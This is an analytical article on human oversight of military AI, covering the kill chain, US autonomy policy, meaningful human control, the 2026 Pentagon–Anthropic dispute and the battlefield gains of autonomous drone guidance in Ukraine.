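# Human oversight of military AI when adversaries are not restrained

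## What is human oversight of a military AI?

Human oversight of military AI means the ways people direct, check and stop software that finds, chooses or attacks targets in war. This software ranges from programs that sort drone video for an analyst to the software in munitions that can pick out a vehicle and attack it without a human operator. Governments, military alliances and campaign groups have proposed different standards for how much control people should keep over such systems, partly because they had different machines and different moments of an attack in mind.

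### From detection to strike

Armed forces divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. A 2026 article in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, uses a common six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a truck-mounted rocket launcher hidden in a wood, finding means noticing it among everything else the sensors pick up. Fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking means following it when it drives off. In the targeting step, staff work out whether the launcher is a lawful target, which weapon suits it and which civilians are nearby, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Engagement is the strike itself. Assessment establishes whether the strike worked or another is needed.

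Militaries can use AI at every step. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes its use in Ukraine. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, takes in feeds from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It runs AI analysis on live video and helps to tell friend from foe. These functions cover most of finding, fixing and tracking. In the targeting step, software can rank targets, match each one to a weapon and give the commander a recommendation with a confidence score. During the engagement, onboard recognition software can help a drone identify its target and navigate. Bondar and Mande report that both uses are already routine in Ukraine. Afterwards, a program can compare images from before and after the strike.

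"Removing the human" can therefore mean removing people from different roles. CSIS estimates that a single small attack drone in Ukraine still takes three to six people to hit one target: a pilot for each drone in the package, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the engagement. A drone that flies itself to a tank the commander has chosen needs no pilot, but a person still chooses the target. Software that chooses the tank takes over the commander's decision, even if a pilot still flies the drone.

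### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The wording has barely changed since the first version of November 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the January 2023 text within 90 days.

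The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the weapon is. A crude device that attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal is autonomous, while a very advanced missile that steers itself to the one ship an officer has picked is semi-autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also pick a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model.

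It can be hard to tell whether a weapon is attacking a target that a commander approved or selecting a new one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved or choosing their own targets.

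A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject, and does not fire weapons itself. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a common intelligence picture for targeting. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that drafts target lists on a headquarters server appears to fall outside it. Tan finds it unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several steps of it. A CSIS paper would classify systems by function, so that any software that can select and engage targets without a further human decision should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. On that view, a decision-support system becomes part of an autonomous weapon once someone removes the approval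 step between its recommendation and the launch.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action at the time.

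An air-defence battery can run in all three modes. Suppose its radar detects incoming missiles, its software distinguishes them from aircraft and birds, and 40 seconds remain to intercept them. In the first mode, the software displays each target and the officer on duty approves or refuses each launch. If she needs eight seconds to check each target, she can check five in the time available, but if twenty missiles are incoming, she has only two seconds for each.

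In the second mode, the same battery fires without the officer's approval on everything it classifies as a hostile missile. She watches, and among twenty correct launches she has to notice the one that is wrong, perhaps at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and cancel it in time.

In the third mode, the battery fires and no one can intervene, because the crew has left it running unattended or the link to a distant control post has failed (a "lost link"). People then influence the battery only through the decisions they made in advance about where to put it, which sector of sky it covers, what kinds of object it may shoot at and for how many hours.

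The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these positions to the directive's categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones a human on it, and fully autonomous ones a human out of it. The match is slightly loose because the directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since they can select and engage targets unless someone stops them. The battery is therefore already an autonomous weapon in its second mode. The directive exempts such supervised defences from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, provided that they protect crewed sites or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and fire at objects, not people.

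### Two standards

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a human in the loop, and, contrary to many news reports, US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that operate without one. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment is also broader than manual control. It includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, all of which a commander may make before launch.

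American officials have kept the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in its line-by-line reading of the revised directive that the wording had not changed and had been central to the US position at the United Nations. Critics object that nobody has defined the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up an old ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association pointed to the same gap. The United States replies that the vagueness is intended. Tan cites a 2016 US statement to the UN that no single level of judgment could suit every environment in which a weapon operates. This argument has some force, because a rule strict enough for a strike in a crowded city would leave a warship unable to defend itself against a salvo of missiles. But the vague wording also gives outsiders little basis for holding a government to account.

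The rival standard is "meaningful human control", under which a person must have real understanding of a use of force and real influence over it. The Cove reports that 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025. US allies have adopted wording that falls between the two standards. Britain's rules for military AI call for "appropriate human oversight", although its wider policy also refers to meaningful human control. NATO's principles combine "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility.

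"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". *Meaningful human control* (2021) traces the concept to the debate on autonomous weapons and observes that writers who agree on the need for control often disagree about what makes it meaningful. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful control, and later work has widely adopted their proposal.

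The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including in cases that have not arisen. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this means the system would have acted differently had the reasons been different. If the battery's commander has good reason to spare airliners, the battery must be one that would hold fire if an airliner appeared, even on a night when none does. A clean record does not prove tracking, because a case that would reveal a failure may not have come up.

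Whether a system meets this condition depends largely on which reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later separated proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the act (shoot down this object now), from distal ones, which are more general and remote (protect the town without killing civilians). A system can follow the first kind perfectly and fail the second. For example, a battery might fire at every fast object in its sector, exactly as its crew instructed, and bring down a friendly aircraft. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) stresses that the condition requires a system to respond to people's moral reasons, so its designers must build the relevant norms into it.

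The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that without such a person, systems are not under meaningful human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be" (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025).

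Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An unattended battery could in principle meet both if its limits reflect what its commander has reason to want and the commander understands how it behaves. An officer who approves recommendations she does not understand could satisfy every rule about keeping a human in the loop and still fail the tracing condition.

### What reliable oversight requires

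A standard on paper does not show whether a particular officer, at a particular screen, could prevent a wrongful strike. For oversight to work reliably, four things have to be true:

1. The person has the information to judge whether the use of force is right.
2. The person has the time to judge it.
3. The person has the power to stop the system, and the stop takes effect before the harm does.
4. All three still hold while an enemy is trying to defeat them.

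The Cove describes a scene that tests the first two. At 02:47 a targeting recommendation reaches an Australian commander. An ally supplied the model, and an allied intelligence cell whose members he has never met spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for his legal officer to advise him. He is in the loop and can refuse, but he has neither a way to see how the model reached its figure nor the time to find out. Even with both, he might defer to the machine when other evidence should make him doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

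An operator's power to stop a weapon depends partly on how the weapon is engineered. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) writes that the directive has secured limits on the area of use and a means of termination since 2023, among other things. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

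The fourth part separates war from other settings in which people supervise machines, such as a factory, where nobody is trying to deceive the supervisor. The Department of Defense's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and cyber-attack alongside ordinary software errors. An enemy can remove the supervisor's power to stop the system by cutting the link, corrupt the supervisor's information by planting decoys, and use up the available time by attacking with many weapons at once.

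### The argument against relying on oversight

Many people who accept all this doubt that such oversight can last. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Military AI will be developed whatever any one state or company decides.
2. A force that removes human control gains an advantage over one that keeps it.
3. Some rival will take that advantage.
4. States that had promised human control will therefore abandon it, or keep it in name and hollow it out.

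The first three lines are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. The inference assumes that a state facing such a rival will match it rather than accept the disadvantage.

The Congressional Research Service reports that American defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so while humans monitor. It quotes the doctrine as saying that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions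 and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Abandonment would be easy to see because a government would change its policy or field a weapon that its old policy ruled out. Hollowing out would be harder to detect. The officer would still sit at the screen and press the button, and the official statement would remain true, even as the ninety seconds shrank to twenty or the recommendations became too many to read.

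## Will military AI be built whatever any one state or company refuses?

People who call military AI inevitable may be making any of three predictions: that armed forces will use AI, that they will field autonomous weapons, or that they will drop human oversight. An army that sorts drone video with software has adopted AI without handing over any decision to attack. A warship whose defences fire automatically at incoming missiles carries an autonomous weapon, yet its crew can still stop the firing. The argument against relying on oversight starts from the first, most modest prediction and needs further premises about advantage and rivalry to reach the third. Treating all three as a single inevitable development assumes the third without arguing for it.

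### Why one refusal may change little

Most of the technology comes from companies that built it for civilian customers. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses how the US government handles its dependence on these companies. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that cloud companies built the computing infrastructure and AI laboratories built the models. The government is among the largest customers of a technology it cannot replicate or easily give up.

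Other governments can buy or download much of the same material. A model that recognises vehicles for a car maker can be retrained on different images to recognise them for a missile. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was using US-built AI to make attack drones and tools for cyberattacks.

Many states also make autonomous weapons. Israel has sold the Harpy since the 1990s. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles and dives on any enemy radar transmitter it detects, so it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all bought it. Turkey now produces its own systems. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had deployed one of them, the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that had been programmed to attack without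 a data link to an operator.

The Pentagon's agreements with individual AI companies are small compared with its planned spending on autonomy. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Its largest agreement with Anthropic, the AI company at the centre of the year's main dispute, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to the same amount with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July, so it had alternatives before the dispute began.

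All this makes it close to certain that armed forces will use AI, even if some states or companies refuse to build it, but how fast they will get it is much less certain. The US government acts as if one country can slow another's progress by limiting what it gets from others. In its June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to help companies prevent "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains a copy on the outputs of someone else's model. Export controls on advanced chips have the same purpose.

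### What the United States adopted in 2026

The Pentagon has not published the targeting doctrine it revised in April, and the public knows it through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting warns that adversaries' advances "may require" completely autonomous systems. The chapter also envisages a move to AI-initiated action that would still leave a human on the loop. Elsewhere, the doctrine tells commanders to avoid over-relying on AI output without human oversight and makes them responsible for lawful conduct whatever automated tool they use. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines.

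The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions is compatible with the doctrine, because the assurance describes present practice and the new chapter is about the future. The assurance also covers only "critical" decisions, so it may not apply to those the department considers routine.

In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered agencies to adopt AI faster and accused competitors of using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He also required that the AI agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon meets that definition if an operator can watch and halt it, even if the operator approves none of its strikes. It arguably also meets the definition if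 an engineer can find out about a wrongful strike the next day and change the software.

Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. It makes human commanders accountable for the use of AI, as did the Biden document it replaced. He is less sure that the administration will carry this out, and writes that an accountability framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Accountability also doesn't guarantee control, since a commander can be answerable for a strike she had no chance to prevent.

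On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its planning team, Project Agincourt, set out a timetable in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, including instructions on robotics career fields. It was to consult Congress on the command's legal powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The target for initial operations is 1 October 2027.

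A four-star headquarters with its own career paths would give autonomous systems a permanent advocate inside the Pentagon and make the policy harder for later administrations to reverse. But the command's name can mislead. Vincent quotes its mission as to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. When Hegseth announced the command, one of his points was that cheap, mass-produced drones could defeat expensive older weapons. The command is therefore good evidence that the United States intends to field drones in very large numbers, but weak evidence about who will decide what they attack. Congress could still influence that, because a new combatant command needs legislation. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

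The United States and others already field weapons that count as autonomous under the directive, such as supervised missile defences. The documents of 2026 point to more of them. They also indicate that officials expect to use a weaker form of human control in future. They leave open the option of removing that control, but none of them orders its removal.

### Anthropic's two limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, comes close to a natural experiment in what happens when a company refuses a military use of AI. Anthropic was a willing military supplier. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in defence and security agencies. ("Department of War" is the administration's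 name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

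Amodei based his company's refusal on the current state of the technology. He wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons need do not exist. He also wrote that these weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. His company might therefore agree later if the models and guardrails improved.

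The Pentagon denied wanting what Anthropic had refused. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Judging by these public statements, the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military could use AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He added that he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department.

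His side has a serious argument. A commander who plans around software has to know beforehand what it will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave an example in a declaration to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make such a call during a fast-moving operation could lead to deaths.

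The US District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The policy was a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A commander therefore faced no risk that the company would switch Claude off during a battle, though he might have had to plan around the two forbidden uses or breach the contract.

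### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security.

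Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, and it won one and lost the other.

The US District Court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing, and misapplied a statute about sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

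The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the second statute also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority read as requiring no malice. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment, but the judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

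The two courts considered partly different safeguards. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were clauses in a contract, and the California court noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But training can also lead a model to decline some requests, whatever the contract permits. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it encodes restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reasoning, a developer that trains a military model to refuse certain tasks may risk the same label.

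Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

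### How easily the Pentagon replaced its supplier

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles: a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". The wording Altman described is looser than Anthropic's. A human can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets, so requiring human responsibility does not by itself rule out lethal autonomous warfare.

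A competitor had filled the gap almost at once, as one would expect if military AI is inevitable. Replacing Anthropic's products in practice took longer. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove them. Bloomberg reported in June that Anthropic's tools were still on the Pentagon's classified networks and had been used in operations in Iran.

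Officials also did not treat advanced models as interchangeable. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the US District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A buyer with perfect substitutes would have had no reason to threaten compulsion in February or to keep negotiating in March. The buyer loses more from a refusal when the supplier is further ahead of its competitors, although that lead may last only until a competitor's next release.

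### What the refusal changed

There is little sign that Anthropic delayed any autonomous weapon. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the two limits had not been a barrier to the armed forces' use of its models. They prohibited things that the Pentagon said it was not doing. If he is right that no current model is reliable enough, the main obstacle to such weapons is technical, and it applies to Anthropic's competitors as well. The refusal did force the Pentagon into a months-long transition to other products while it was fighting a war in Iran.

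Anthropic's refusal had a larger effect on contract terms, though mostly the opposite of what the company wanted. In NSPM-11, the White House instructed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. They must also revise their purchasing rules to bring in models quickly from multiple vendors, which weakens each vendor's bargaining position.

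Nguyen reads the ban on disabling as the government's answer to who controls a deployed system. The ban protects the chain of command from a supplier that might cut off a system during a war, and the memorandum separately requires that the government's own people be able to correct the system. But the ban also removes an outside check, because the company that understood the model best could not stop it if a military's internal controls failed.

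The evidence on norms is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on military uses of its Gemini models. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The dispute turned a clause in a procurement contract into a public argument about who should set the limits on military AI. Nguyen concludes that this authority belongs with Congress.

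But other companies have also seen that refusal can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars from cancelled contracts. In October, 17 former national security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. A developer that agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons now has a strong reason not to say so.

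This is one case involving a general-purpose language model, in one country, under an administration that did much more than change suppliers. It cannot show what would happen if all the leading developers refused together, or if the company that refused made a component that nobody else could supply.

A government that refuses also controls more than a company does. Anthropic could withdraw its own product but had no say over what the Pentagon did with another company's. A state decides how its own forces fight, so it can keep people in control of its weapons even if no other state does, and it can negotiate agreements with other states not to use certain weapons. It cannot make a rival follow its example, and the disadvantage it accepts through restraint depends on how much a force gains by removing the human.

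## How much does a force gain by removing the human?

A force that hands a task to software can act faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person to decide. It can also keep fighting when the radio link to its operators fails, and run more machines with the same number of people. The gain depends on the task and on whether the software steers the weapon, approves the shot or chooses the target.

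### Seconds against hours

Speed matters most in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 850 metres per second. It will arrive in about 35 seconds (30,000 ÷ 850), but the crew has less time than that to act. If interceptors average 1,000 metres per second and the ship must destroy the missile at least five kilometres out, it must launch within about 24 seconds of detection. The software might need the first five of those seconds to classify the missile.

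If the ship fires as soon as the software has classified the missile, the interceptor meets it 14 kilometres out. If it misses, the crew can take two seconds to notice and still fire again in time. If an officer takes eight seconds to approve the first shot, the interceptor meets the missile 10 kilometres out, and another launch would come about one second too late. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, waiting for her approval raises the chance that the missile gets through from 9% to 30%. If ten missiles arrive together, she can check only two before it is too late to launch, and the ship never fires at the other eight.

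These are round numbers, and the result depends heavily on the missile's speed. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second would take ten minutes to cover the same 30 kilometres, so eight seconds would hardly matter. Even against the fast missile, nearly all the time saved comes from no longer requiring approval for each shot. An officer who watches and can cancel a launch doesn't delay the defence unless she intervenes, so removing her too would save almost no time.

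A bridge, by contrast, will still be there tomorrow, so a commander and a lawyer can spend an hour reviewing a long-range strike on it before launch and lose almost nothing. For the 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar interviewed an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone. Before each mission he receives a 15- to 20-page plan that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute. One target was more than 1,250 kilometres away, over six hours' flight at 200 kilometres an hour.

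Attacks on moving vehicles fall in between. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between a drone and its pilot. A truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour covers 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. Letting software on the drone do the steering removes the delay, and a person can still choose which truck to attack.

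Ukraine's air defences are starting to use the same advantage. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November, in which software completed the attack after locking on. With more autonomy, interceptors could launch on their own when radar detects a raid. Ukraine also has automated gun turrets that find drones with computer vision. The turrets have shot down their first targets, including jet-powered Geran-5s, according to a Romanian news report, Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*.

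### Air combat

Close combat between fighter aircraft also rewards fast reactions. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated contest called AlphaDogfight, in which a program from the small American company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The contest favoured the program, because the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which real sensors might not, and because the program made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in pilots' training.

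DARPA and the US Air Force later installed AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights, but officials never said which aircraft won. In 2025 Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence company, had an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range and signal to the pilot on board when to fire.

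These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter in combat, but weaker evidence that it flies better than a human pilot does outside a simulator. They did not test whether software should decide whom to fight. A commander can usually declare an aircraft hostile before a dogfight begins and leave the split-second turns to the software.

### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

Forces in Ukraine have handed control to software mainly because drones lose their radio link to the pilot. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. Jammers drown out the signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands. CSIS reports that Russian portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a drone tends to lose the link as it nears its target. Hills can also block the signal, and Ukrainian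 jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones.

Software guides the drone over this last stretch. The pilot flies until the target appears on screen, places a cursor on it and flips a switch. The software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, with or without a link to the pilot. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away does so well before it reaches the jammer. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the development of one such module, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. Early versions could guide a drone for 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres.

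The same article describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Russian jammers stopped two attempts with ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot named Lipa and his navigator used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They agreed on the building, locked on and let the drone steer itself. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody knew whether it had harmed anyone inside.

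The technology spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Trench Art dates large-scale AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Russia developed similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in 2025 that Russia's Tyuvik drones could strike without a link once operators had set the target.

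In all these cases a person still chooses what to attack, but usually cannot change that decision once the link fails. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach its target. If the link fails early in that time and a civilian then walks up to the target, nobody can call off the attack.

Machine guidance is only one way around jamming. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, and its pilot can steer or abort until impact. Russia adopted these drones on a large scale. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. A soldier quoted in the same article called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Cables limit range and can snag, so fibre does not replace machine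 guidance everywhere. But it shows that part of the advantage came from removing the radio link, which a force can do while keeping the pilot in control.

A weapon that can finish its mission without a link protects its owner from disruption by suppliers as well as from enemy jamming. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a SpaceX satellite service that Ukrainian forces use, disrupted crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

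### How firm the hit rates are

CSIS estimates that machine guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If attempts are independent, the average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate, or 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. Suppose a basic drone costs $400 and a guidance module costs $75, the middle of the $50 to $100 range that one maker gave. The average cost of a hit then falls from about $2,700 to about $630.

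Machine guidance helps average pilots more than highly skilled ones. Highly skilled pilots hit with 30–50% of their drones without guidance, so at 40% they need 2.5 drones for each hit. Guidance roughly halves that number, while for an average pilot it cuts the number by four-fifths. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making a novice with guidance more effective than an expert without it, which matters to an army short of people.

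The figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. They come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers whose accounts agreed, and CSIS doesn't report how many attacks they cover. The study also describes guided drones as striking within a "reasonable radius", so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it. Two other figures come from sellers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, but he called the result preliminary. DroneXL (2026) noted that the Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of "over 70%" appears in a sales pamphlet. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

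Helsing's HX-2, a German attack drone, had a lower reported hit rate in combat than in a test. It hit 15 of 17 targets in a Lithuanian exercise, according to Razomua's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. At the front it hit five of 14, or 36%, according to a Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper WELT and summarised in Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. With so few attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, but even 61% is below the 70–80% in the interviews.

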